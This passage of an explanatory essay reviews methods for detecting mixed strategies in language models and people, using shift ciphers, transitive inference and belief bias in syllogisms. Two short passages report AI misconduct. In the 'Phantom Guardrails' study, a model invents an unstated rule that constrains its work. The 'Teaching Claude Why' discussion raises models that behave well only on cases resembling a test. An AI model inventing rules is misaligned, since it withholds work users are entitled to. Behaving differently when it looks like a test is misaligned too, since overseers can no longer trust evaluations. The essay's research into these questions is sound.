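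The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, and each could answer at least one question in every family. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

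These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The gap between the two kinds of accuracy still shows that the five best models had some ability in every family of questions but did not always use it.

Repeats and variants test different things, however. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8, and then in 12 boxes of 9. If it sometimes gets each version wrong, and equally often, it may be using one unreliable method for both. If it is always right about boxes of 8 and always wrong about boxes of 9, it may have memorized the first answer. Either pattern would lower its score for consistency across the family, but researchers would need to repeat each version to tell them apart. Kelly and colleagues score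 repeats of single questions as well as whole families, which allows this comparison.

Repeats are useful with people too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people short reasoning problems and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. In one problem, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the participant has to say where Chicago now is relative to him. People's first and second answers were moderately consistent, although this varied by problem type, so some of their errors were more than momentary slips.

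### Shift ciphers

Repeating items can show that some are harder than others, but not why. To find out, researchers can sort the items by a property that should affect performance under one strategy but not under its rivals. They must choose these properties before looking at the results, because in any large set of items some property will match the pattern of errors by chance.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, did this with a shift cipher, a simple code that moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader recovers the word by moving each letter back 3 places. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, which were leading models in 2023 and 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the study now matters mainly for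 its method.

Shift ciphers are useful because three possible causes of difficulty can vary separately. A larger shift takes more counting. Some shifts are much more common in online text than others, and the most common is 13, which people use in internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. The answer can be any string of letters, from a common word to nonsense.

The researchers made seven-letter strings and sorted them into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned them. The most probable group included "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable included "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". They encoded 100 strings from each group with each of the 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 items.

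GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts when the prompt only asked it to decode a string. Its average score rose to 32 per cent when the prompt included an example decoded letter by letter. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic. Giving it a rule for turning letters into numbers improved its scores but left them well short of perfect, so not knowing where letters come in the alphabet was not the whole problem.

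Prabhakar and colleagues considered four processes that might explain these results, each with its own prediction.

| Process | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, which applies the rule without error | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy reasoning, which may slip at each move along the alphabet | Falls as the number of moves grows |
| Memorisation of familiar shifts | Much higher at 13 than elsewhere |
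| Probabilistic reasoning, which favours likely answers | Higher for common words than for nonsense |

Noisy reasoning gives a more exact prediction if the model can count in either direction. Each letter shifted by 25 can be decoded with 25 moves back or 1 forward, so a shift of k needs the smaller of k and 26 − k moves per letter. Suppose each move is right 99 per cent of the time and errors never cancel out. A seven-letter word then takes 7 moves at shift 25, 84 at shift 12 and 91 at shift 13, and the chances of decoding it correctly are 93, 43 and 40 per cent. Accuracy should therefore be lowest at shift 13, where memorisation predicts a peak.

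GPT-4's accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and recovered at the largest shifts, as expected if it reasoned noisily and could shift letters in either direction. But accuracy also jumped at shift 13, and it was much higher for common words than for nonsense. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 per cent of the most probable strings and 26 per cent of the least probable. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

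To separate these influences, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each of several factors while the others stay the same:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 I + b_2 O + b_3 F + b_4 k + b_5 \min(k,\,26-k)$$

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and I and O are the log probabilities of the encoded text and of the correct answer. The shift is k, and F is how common that shift is in a large collection of web text. Probabilistic reasoning predicts an effect of O, memorisation an effect of F, and two-way noisy reasoning an effect of the last term. O, F, the last term and k all had highly significant effects.

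The same 500 strings appear at every shift, so the 12,500 answers are not fully independent, and the p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ probably overstate the certainty. The peak at 13 and the 44-point difference between common words and nonsense are more convincing, because each is large and is predicted by only one of the processes.

A significant effect for each factor does not show that GPT-4 had several strategies, because one process could be sensitive to all of them. The regression also assumes that the factors' effects add together on every item, so it cannot be used to distinguish a mixture from a blend.

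### When the steps and the answer disagree

GPT-4's written steps provide further evidence. Each step gave one letter, and the final answer should have been those letters joined together, but often it was not. For instance, if the steps gave S, T, A and Z, a model biased toward likely words might still answer STAY. That answer would be wrong if the correct answer was STAZ, but right if the correct answer was STAY and the last step was mistaken.

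Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often the steps and the answer were right for 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings at two shifts.

| Strings and shift | Both right | Only steps right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Nonsense, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Common words, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

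At shift 4, GPT-4 reached the right answer despite faulty steps 34 times when the answer was a common word, but only once when it was nonsense. It also gave a wrong answer after correct steps twice as often when the right answer was nonsense. Both results suggest that GPT-4 was biased toward answering with likely words.

Word probability had little effect on the steps. Every step was right for 26 common words and 21 nonsense strings at shift 4, and for 16 of each at shift 13. The steps were less accurate at 13 than at 4, so they showed no sign of the peak. At these two shifts, the steps look like noisy reasoning, and the effects of familiarity and word probability appear mainly in the move from the steps to the answer.

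The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could reach an answer at shift 13 either through its written steps or directly from memory, and that memory could correct mistakes in the steps. This would explain why it recovered from faulty steps with 19 nonsense strings at shift 13 but only one at shift 4. It is unlikely to have seen "levjspx" in code before, so it must have remembered more than whole words. It may have learned pairs of letters, such as F for S, which work for any string but only at that shift.

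These mismatches show that something besides the steps affected many answers, but not whether each answer came from one route or a combination. If the steps gave S, T, A, Z and the answer was STAY, that would suggest a blend, with three letters taken from the steps and the last changed to make a word. A completely different answer would suggest that GPT-4 had not used the steps. Counting mismatches does not distinguish these cases, but comparing the steps and answers letter by letter could.

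When the researchers told GPT-4 to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter and work out the letters silently, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps, so writing out the letters clearly mattered. But GPT-4 did about as well as before when the example's steps contained random wrong letters, so it seems to have used the example mainly as a guide to format.

GPT-4's mistakes in the steps were partly systematic. At shifts 20 to 23, it often moved letters the right number of places for the shorter route but in the wrong direction. At shift 21, for example, it should have moved them 5 places forward but often moved them 5 back. A constant chance of error at each move would not produce this mistake so often. "Noisy reasoning" is therefore a rough description of what GPT-4 did, and nobody observed it making individual moves along the alphabet.

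Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's performance reflects both memorisation and "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". The case for some kind of reasoning is good, because accuracy depended on how much counting a shift required and GPT-4 could decode shifts that are rare online. The case for memorisation depends heavily on the shift of 13, because the other common shifts, 1 and 3, require little counting. But 13 is the best shift for testing memorisation, since it is both the most familiar and the hardest to count.

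### Tests of later models

The idea that word probability and familiarity should matter came from *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. The paper argued that a model trained to predict each next piece of text from what came before (autoregression) should do better when the answer is likely text and the task is common, even if neither affects how hard the task is in principle.

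This influence persisted in an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, even though OpenAI had also trained it to solve problems through long chains of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model did much better than older models overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

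The familiarity effect was easier to miss. o1 did about as well at shift 12 as at shift 13 when the answers were probable, but better at 13 when they were less probable. Similarly, it sorted ordinary word lists equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did better at alphabetical order when all the words began with "i". An effect can disappear when a test is so easy that almost every answer is right, so researchers need hard items to find it.

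McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens (pieces of text) in o1's hidden chain of thought. When forming acronyms, o1 was right every time with first letters and 99.9 per cent of the time with second letters, which is the rarer task, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for shift 12 than for shift 13. Token counts can therefore reveal a difference that accuracy scores do not, although the counts were almost the same within the other three pairs of common and rare tasks.

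In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that the advantage of a familiar shift can depend on the text. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it decoded every English text at shift 3, but only 80 per cent at shift 6 and 68 per cent at shift 9. For nonsense texts, it scored 28, 40 and 32 per cent. Shift 3, which most tutorials use, was therefore easier only when the words were real. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. With only 25 texts per condition, the differences among the nonsense scores may be due to chance, but the drop from 100 to 28 per cent at shift 3 is too large for chance to explain.

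They also gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, one nonsense phrase to encode. It failed all five times, although it could produce correct intermediate steps. The right answer was "udnler coptzh", and R1's answers included "udnler copthz" and "udnler copszh". These are no more like English than the right answer, so a bias toward real words does not explain these errors. R1 may have had trouble copying its own letters.

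Stronger evidence of that attraction comes from longer passages. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three examples of an unnamed cipher and asked them to decode a new text. The models often wrote a synonym of the correct word, which neither decoding every letter nor ignoring the code would produce. Li and colleagues conclude that the models decoded part of a text and inferred the rest from its meaning, so such answers are good candidates for a blend of the two.

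They then added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 59 to 25 per cent, and that of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24 to 6 per cent. This fits the idea that the models relied on context, although noisy text may also be harder to decode for other reasons.

The original test has become almost too easy for newer models. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, used the test's most probable strings, 25 at each shift. When simply asked to work step by step, Llama 3.1 scored 44 per cent, GPT-4o 80 per cent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini 94 to 98 per cent, depending on how long it was set to reason. At its best, o3-mini made only 10 errors in 625 answers, too few for a regression to separate several causes.

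*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports an informal check in which three chat models could read an English sentence at shift 13. This is the easiest case because the shift is familiar and the words are likely. Neither of these 2026 tests used nonsense strings, so they show that models have become much better at decoding ordinary words, but not that word probability has stopped mattering. A useful test of current models would combine rare shifts with long nonsense strings.

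Even copying can be hard enough for such comparisons. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested whether leading models could reproduce strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. Every model became less accurate as the strings grew, and did especially badly when the same sequences kept recurring. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a copying rule that works only up to a certain length.

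Occasional slips could also make longer strings harder, as with the bookkeeper's long columns. Repetition is more informative than length, because a rule that copies symbols by position should work just as well on a repetitive string, while a procedure that finds its place by searching for the last few symbols it copied could easily jump to the wrong spot. That would still be a single procedure with a particular weakness, so the result is not evidence of a mixture.

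### Sorting subjects by their answers

Researchers cannot always name in advance the properties that should make items hard. They can then look for groups of subjects who find different items hard. Most such methods build on item response models, which examiners use to estimate a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

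$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A subject with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on an item with a difficulty of 0, and a 27 per cent chance on one with a difficulty of 2. In this model, an item that is harder for one subject is harder for every subject. That can fail when subjects use different strategies. Someone who counts along the alphabet should find shift 2 easier than shift 13, while someone who knows only the forum code should find shift 13 easier.

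A mixture item response model gives each item a separate difficulty in each class of subjects. A latent-class model is simpler, as it drops the scale of ability and gives each class its own chance of success on each item. "Latent" means that each subject's class is inferred from the answers rather than known in advance.

Suppose counters have a 90 per cent chance of getting shift 2 right and a 40 per cent chance of getting shift 13 right, while people who know the forum code have chances of 30 and 90 per cent. Someone gets shift 2 wrong and shift 13 right. The probability of this result is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for a counter and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for someone who knows the code. If the classes are equally common, the chance that this person knows the code is 0.63/(0.04 + 0.63), or 94 per cent. In practice the chances of success are unknown too, so a computer program typically starts with a guess,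 assigns people to classes, re-estimates the chances, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

The resulting classes may not correspond to strategies. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that people may also differ in how they read a question or how hard they try, and that a well-fitting mixture does not show which process is responsible. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) warns that classes need not be real groups, and that a model may fit better with extra classes only because they absorb leftover differences between items. A researcher who finds two classes should therefore check whether the classes differ on the items where the proposed strategies predict a difference.

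Researchers already apply item response models to language models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits one to exam questions, using the probability a model gives to an answer as well as whether the answer is right. One general ability seems to describe some subjects much better than others, since the main dimension accounts for about 56 per cent of the variation in college biology but only about 26 per cent in abstract algebra. Algebra might be a good place to look for a mixture, although random guessing on hard questions would also produce a low figure. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adds the length of the chain of thought, which could help separate models that reach the same answers with different amounts of work.

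A researcher could look for a mixture within a single language model by treating each run through the test as a separate subject. If the model used one strategy throughout some runs and another throughout the rest, the runs would fall into two classes. If it remembered the answers to the same items on every run and worked out the others, all the runs would fall into one class, and the researcher would have to sort the items instead.

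## Finding mixtures by comparing conditions

A change of conditions can harm one strategy and spare another, as when a memory load pushed people from the opposites rule towards similarity. Researchers can use such changes to look for mixtures, but a drop in accuracy is not enough, because a harder condition should also lower the scores of someone with only one strategy. A crossover, where the same change improves performance in one condition and worsens it in another, is more informative.

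Suppose that thinking about each finger makes a pianist play worse on a piece she has played for years but better on one she is reading for the first time. Since it sometimes helps, it can't simply be a distraction, and she probably plays the two pieces in different ways. If she played both pieces worse, but the new one more so, she might just have a single skill that is less secure on new music.

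### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Language models usually do worse when a test changes the rules of a task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed the rules while keeping the kind of reasoning the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. Other tasks swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game, or required chords for a guitar with unusual tuning. GPT-4 and three other models of the time mostly beat chance under the new rules but did much worse than under the usual ones.

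A model that overlooked the new rule would also do badly, so Wu and colleagues added simple checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed them. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

It is harder to rule out that the new tasks were simply more difficult. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician who knows a tune in one key may need an extra step to name its notes in another. Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew longer. They took this as a sign of memorisation, but a single procedure would produce the same pattern if its steps were less practised in the other bases. If a model handles each digit correctly 99 per cent of the time in base 10 and 90 per cent of the time in base 9, going from two digits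 to four lowers its accuracy from 98 to 96 per cent in base 10 and from 81 to 66 per cent in base 9.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. So experience with a base mattered more than its closeness to base 10. This result doesn't show whether experience helped the models remember answers or carry out the steps more reliably.

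Changing the instructions to switch an old habit on and off is more revealing. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes a model that had to propose fixes for failures in a game-like task. When the instructions left open whether there were unstated rules, the model invented a rule against repetition in 15 of 60 attempts. Many board games have such a rule, but this task did not. When a sentence ruled out unstated rules, the model invented the rule in none of 60 attempts. The habit also disappeared when the instructions no longer presupposed a failure. Evidently, the model could work without the imported rule and used it to fill a gap.

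### Comparing ranks and following a chain

The best crossover so far comes from transitive inference, the subject of the five-item test for animals. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and language models make this inference in two ways.

Most people can tell that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even if they have never compared them before, because they know roughly how large each one is and can compare the sizes directly. Russin and colleagues call this the geometric strategy, though "ranking" is a plainer name. But someone who learns that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe may have to link the statements one by one to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin and colleagues call this the algebraic strategy, or more plainly "chaining".

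The two strategies make opposite predictions about distance, the number of links between two items in the order. If a subject's sense of each rank is imprecise, neighbours are easy to confuse and distant items are not. Chaining gets harder with distance, because a longer chain takes more steps and the subject may run out of time or lose the thread. In symbols, the chances of a correct answer at distance d are

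$$P_{\text{ranking}} = \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad P_{\text{chaining}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(L \le K \mid d)$$

σ measures how imprecise the ranks are, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d/σ into a probability. L is the number of steps the chain takes, and K is the number the subject can manage. If L is greater than K, the subject guesses and is right half the time. The subject may also start in the wrong direction, reach the end of the order, and conclude that the other item is on the other side.

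To illustrate the prediction, Russin and colleagues set σ to 3 and let K range from 1 to 5, with an order of nine items in which the first and last never appear in questions. The formulas give these results.

| Distance | Ranking | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

The exact figures depend on the settings, but the directions do not.

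### Familiar and new items

Russin and colleagues tested the prediction on 40 people. Each person learned the order in which some aliens preferred seven pictured objects by answering 100 questions about objects next to each other in that order. People then took two tests. One used the same objects, but grey boxes covered the clues on the screen, so people had to rely on what they had learned. The other used objects they had never seen, with all the necessary clues visible.

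In the researchers' fitted models, a typical participant's accuracy on familiar objects rose from 74 per cent for neighbours to 92 per cent for objects six links apart, while accuracy on new objects fell from 94 to 70 per cent. People also took longer to answer questions about new objects as the distance grew, from about 5 seconds to 15, but took about 2 or 3 seconds for familiar objects at any distance.

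The new objects cannot simply have been harder, since people did better on them at short distances. The clues also did not force people to chain, because people could have used them to work out everyone's rank before answering, and then distance should have helped. But the two tests differed both in the objects and in whether clues were visible, so the experiment does not show which difference made people change strategy.

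The same people took both tests, so the crossover does not come just from averaging people who rank with people who chain. But only 22 of the 40 people showed both distance effects in their own accuracy. Each test had only 40 questions, so many of the others may have failed to show the pattern by chance. Response times were more consistent across people, and 39 of the 40 responded more slowly at greater distances on new objects.

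The researchers then tested 22 language models. For familiar items, they used real orderings, such as countries by population or animals by weight, and gave the models no other information. For new items, they assigned heights to common first names and listed the comparisons between neighbours. Four models did too poorly on the real orderings to be useful. Fifteen of the other 18 showed the same reversal as people, becoming more accurate with distance on familiar items and less accurate on new ones.

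The models gave these answers without a chain of thought, so their falling accuracy on new items does not show that they worked through the statements one at a time. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to fit enough consecutive steps into the computation behind a single word. Better evidence of chaining is that when the models could write out their reasoning, in 18 of 19 models more distant pairs of new items required more text, and new items required more text than familiar ones. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and all 22 models were much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Such short chains might be too easy for those stronger models to show any effect.

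Chaining doesn't always produce the reversal either. The researchers also trained small networks from scratch to reason in four different ways. In three of these ways, the networks needed more steps for distant pairs. In the fourth, the networks wrote down each conclusion as they went, such as "Leo is taller than Owen", and needed slightly fewer steps, perhaps because they had found a shortcut. Accuracy that falls with distance is good evidence against ranking, but a subject whose accuracy does not fall might still be chaining.

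### When the statements contradict what one knows

A subject given a list of statements about familiar items can use either strategy. Russin and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying whether the statements matched the real order. In a congruent context, the statements agreed with the real order. In a reversed context, they all contradicted it, so New Mexico had more people than Kansas, and Texas had more than California. In a shuffled context, the order was random. The researchers instructed the language models to use only the comparisons given.

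In 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a real ordering, the model's direct answers were more accurate when the statements in the context matched the real order than when they reversed it. The models with the best knowledge of the real order tended to do worst in reversed contexts. Allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy in reversed contexts by at least 10 percentage points in 89 of the 110 combinations. Pairs of items far apart in the order generally needed more reasoning than pairs close together.

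When the small networks answered directly, they scored below chance in reversed contexts. Confusion alone would only have lowered their scores to chance, so the order they had learned must have been producing wrong answers. The language models rarely fell far below chance, so their prior knowledge seems to have disrupted their use of the statements without fully replacing it.

Another 99 people read scrambled statements about the weights of nine animals and then compared two of the animals according to the statements. Accuracy rose with distance for the 49 people whose statements were true and fell with distance for the 50 whose statements gave a shuffled order. The median response time was 1.9 seconds in the first group and 10.3 seconds in the second.

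Far more people dropped out or scored at chance in the shuffled group, which could have biased the comparison. The crossover held when the researchers added back everyone who had scored at chance. Both groups contained fast people whose times did not rise with distance and slow people whose times did, so the statements changed how common each strategy was, but people within each group still used different ones.

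### Disabling one strategy at a time

If ranking and chaining use separate machinery, researchers should be able to damage either one without damaging the other. Russin and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular combination of its internal numbers, that rose with an item's rank. Erasing this direction made the model worse at answering directly about familiar items but did not impair the answers it gave after reasoning.

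The researchers then disabled the 32 attention heads, out of the model's 4,096, that drew most on the relevant statements while the model reasoned. Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. Accuracy after reasoning fell on new items and in reversed contexts, but direct answers about familiar items hardly changed. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect. The pattern held for countries, cities and US states, and also in the small networks.

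This is the same kind of evidence as the two brain injuries that shifted rats' behaviour in opposite directions. It is stronger than the behavioural crossover because it doesn't depend on a theory of why distance matters, but it doesn't identify all of either mechanism. When the researchers wrote a different order along the rank direction in Qwen3-32B, the model's direct answers shifted only slightly towards that order, so it must also store or use ranks in other ways.

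Similar evidence from people is suggestive. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not put names in order when the statements relating them were scrambled. In a 2006 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, people did better on new pairs if they had learned the ordering after taking midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory. They may have learned the ranks better because they relied less on remembered statements, but the experiment had only 11 people per drug.

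A network's training also affected which strategies it acquired. Russin and colleagues trained small networks on 100 orderings of the same items. Learning ranks is worthwhile only if the same order keeps coming back. When a few orderings were very common, the networks learned the items' ranks in those orderings but did poorly with new ones. When all the orderings were equally common, the networks learned to chain but did not memorise ranks well. When the frequencies fell between these extremes, the networks did both.

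### What this means for animals

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether a pigeon or monkey that prefers B to D in the five-item test has reasoned. In the cognitive explanation, as Allen describes it in *Transitive inference in animals*, the animal represents the whole series and uses it to choose between the items. The associative explanation attributes the choice to the rewards each item has brought. Some direct evidence supports the idea that B gains value from A. In one experiment, pigeons always earned food for choosing A over B, but only half the time for choosing C over D. Choosing B or D never earned food, and nothing in the training implied an order between them, yet the pigeons preferred B.

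Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers included distance effects in their case that monkeys are rational. But Carlos De Lillo and colleagues pointed out that a simple artificial network that learns by correcting its errors shows them too.

Under Russin and colleagues' analysis, the classic effect becomes evidence against step-by-step deduction in these experiments. Animals, like people with familiar items, do better when items are further apart. Ranking predicts this, whereas an animal that linked the premises one by one should do worse. The effect does not decide between Allen's two explanations, because an animal could compare ranks by reading them off a mental map of the series or by choosing whichever item has more value.

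As far as Russin and colleagues know, no other animal has shown the reverse effect. Other animals might still be able to chain, because pigeons may spend months learning the same four pairs, and that kind of experience favours ranking. A fair test would train an animal on many different orders and then present a new order with its comparisons still in view.

Some animals draw conclusions from very little experience. Allen describes an experiment in which a chicken watched a stranger fight a bird that already dominated the chicken. The chicken never attacked a stranger that won, but was much more likely to attack and defeat one that lost. One fight leaves little time to learn ranks gradually, although the chicken might simply have become afraid of a bird that it saw win. The experiment involves only two links, so it can't show whether longer chains of inference are harder. Baboons might be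 better subjects, because a troop of 80 has 3,160 possible pairs and monkeys adjust quickly when the hierarchy changes. After such a change, a baboon that works out ranks by linking known relationships should have more trouble with pairs that are far apart in rank, at least until it has learned the new ranks.

### Belief and logic

Reversed contexts are one example of a content effect, in which people or models reason better when the subject matter supports the right answer. Psychologists have long studied this with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People accept bad arguments more readily when the conclusion is true. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. The same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that mice are insects, since insects and mice both need oxygen.

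*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in several models of the period, including GPT-3.5. Content had no detectable effect on accuracy in an easy task, such as deciding what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, but it had a substantial effect on syllogisms, in both models and people. Like people, most of the models were also better at checking a realistic rule, such as a minimum drinking age, than an arbitrary one about letters and numbers on cards.

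Some later models show almost none of the bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models and found that 12 did better when logic and belief agreed. The difference was under 2 percentage points in the best models and as much as 46.9 in a weaker one. However, half of the 160 syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted these with the unbelievable ones. A model that rejected anything unfamiliar would therefore appear biased by belief, which may partly explain the larger differences.

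Everyday reasoning can be even more sensitive to content. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports that 79 per cent of people said coffee on a table would get colder after someone turned on the stove, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of a stew on the table. The stew score is too low to come from guessing, but it does not clearly show a failure to reason, because people may have assumed that whoever turned on the stove was about to heat the stew. The 46 language models in the study made many of the same errors as people, but the strongest, including GPT-5.2, were more accurate than people and shared fewer of their errors.

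A content effect is a difference in accuracy that may come from a competition between belief and reasoning, or from a single way of reasoning that works less well with some subject matter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* favours the second explanation, partly because one model's answers became least like people's when the attention heads most sensitive to content were disabled.

### Estimating the two influences

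In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby published the process-dissociation procedure, a method he developed for memory. It estimates two influences by comparing a condition in which they lead to the same response with one in which they oppose each other. *Attention, memory and consciousness* describes an experiment in which people read some words, solved anagrams of others, and later heard a further list. In one test they had to call a word "old" if they had met it in any of these ways, so remembering the occasion and merely finding the word familiar both led to the right answer. In the other test they had to call only the heard words "old". A word they had read might still feel familiar, which would incline them to say "old", but they would reject it if they remembered reading it.

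Belief and logic can take the place of familiarity and recollection. Let R be the chance that reasoning settles the answer, and B the chance that the answer follows belief when reasoning doesn't settle it. When belief and logic agree, either one leads to the correct answer. When they conflict, the subject makes a belief-driven error only if reasoning fails and belief takes over:

$$\text{correct when they agree} = R + (1-R)B$$
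$$\text{errors when they conflict} = (1-R)B$$

Suppose a subject is right on 90 per cent of problems where belief and logic agree, and makes belief-driven errors on 40 per cent of those where they conflict. Subtracting one equation from the other gives R = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Then B = 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Reasoning determines the answer to half the problems, and on the rest the subject's answer matches belief 80 per cent of the time. If there are only two possible answers, someone who guessed whenever reasoning failed would have a B of 0.5, so a B of 0.8 means that belief influences the remaining answers, but not that it determines four-fifths of them.

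The method also gives rough estimates for Russin and colleagues' shuffled animals. Half of those questions happened to agree with the animals' real weights. For neighbouring animals, people correctly answered 95 per cent of the questions that agreed with real weights and 76 per cent of those that conflicted, which gives R = 0.71 and B = 0.83. For more distant animals, they correctly answered about 85 and 58 per cent, which gives R = 0.43 and B = 0.74. Distance therefore reduced reasoning much more than the influence of belief, as expected if people were chaining.

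The equations assume that reasoning and belief are independent, meaning that belief is as likely to favour an answer on problems that reasoning settles as on those it does not. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* explains that memory researchers have also considered the possibilities that the two processes never occur together or that one always accompanies the other. Each assumption gives a different estimate from the same scores of 90 and 40 per cent.

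| Assumption | Problems on which reasoning is available | Problems on which belief is available |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 80% |
| Never both on the same problem | 50% | 40% |
| Belief present whenever reasoning is | 50% | 90% |

The estimate for reasoning is the same in every row only if reasoning works equally well whether or not belief agrees with it. Suppose instead that reasoning settles 70 per cent of problems when belief agrees and only 40 per cent when belief conflicts, and that belief decides two-thirds of the rest. The scores are still 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The standard equations would give a single R of 0.5, which is wrong for both conditions.

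Language models probably violate this assumption. In one of Russin and colleagues' reversed contexts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was linking statements about state populations when it added "Texas > Kansas", which is true in reality but was not among the statements. The model's knowledge had entered the reasoning itself and led to the wrong answer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought about syllogisms frequently have the same belief bias as direct answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that models learn ways of reasoning that do not depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

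Russin and colleagues' interventions do not establish the independence assumption, because two mechanisms can influence each other on a particular problem even if a researcher can disable either one separately. Jacoby checked the assumption by looking for changes that affect one estimate but not the other. The results with the shuffled animals nearly pass this check, although B also fell slightly with distance.

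### A disposition that does not carry over

Comparing conditions can also show how widely a model's disposition extends, as well as its abilities. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of making older Claude models behave better. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself.

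The direct training produced poor transfer, not a crossover, and this has two natural explanations. The model may have acquired a real but narrow disposition that works only in situations like the test. Or it may have learned to give a certain response whenever a case resembles the test, while its old tendencies still govern its behavior elsewhere. New cases that look like the test but call for a different response could help distinguish these explanations. Direct training should make a model that relies on resemblance worse on the new cases even as it improves on the original ones, whereas a model with a narrow but real disposition should improve on both.

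## Finding mixtures in the pattern of errors

Suppose a child works out 58 − 32 and writes 26. She may understand subtraction, or she may just take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which also gives 26. If she also writes 26 for 52 − 38, where the right answer is 14, she is almost certainly not borrowing, because taking the smaller digit from the larger produces that error.

In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend tests of this kind for comparing people, animals and machines. Several processes can lead to success, so they favour "signature testing", in which researchers look mainly for errors, biases and other patterns, over "success testing", which records only whether the subject solved the problem. A signature is a pattern that one strategy predicts and its rivals do not. Examples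 include the opposite effects of distance on ranking and chaining, and the mismatches between GPT-4's written steps and its answers to shift ciphers.

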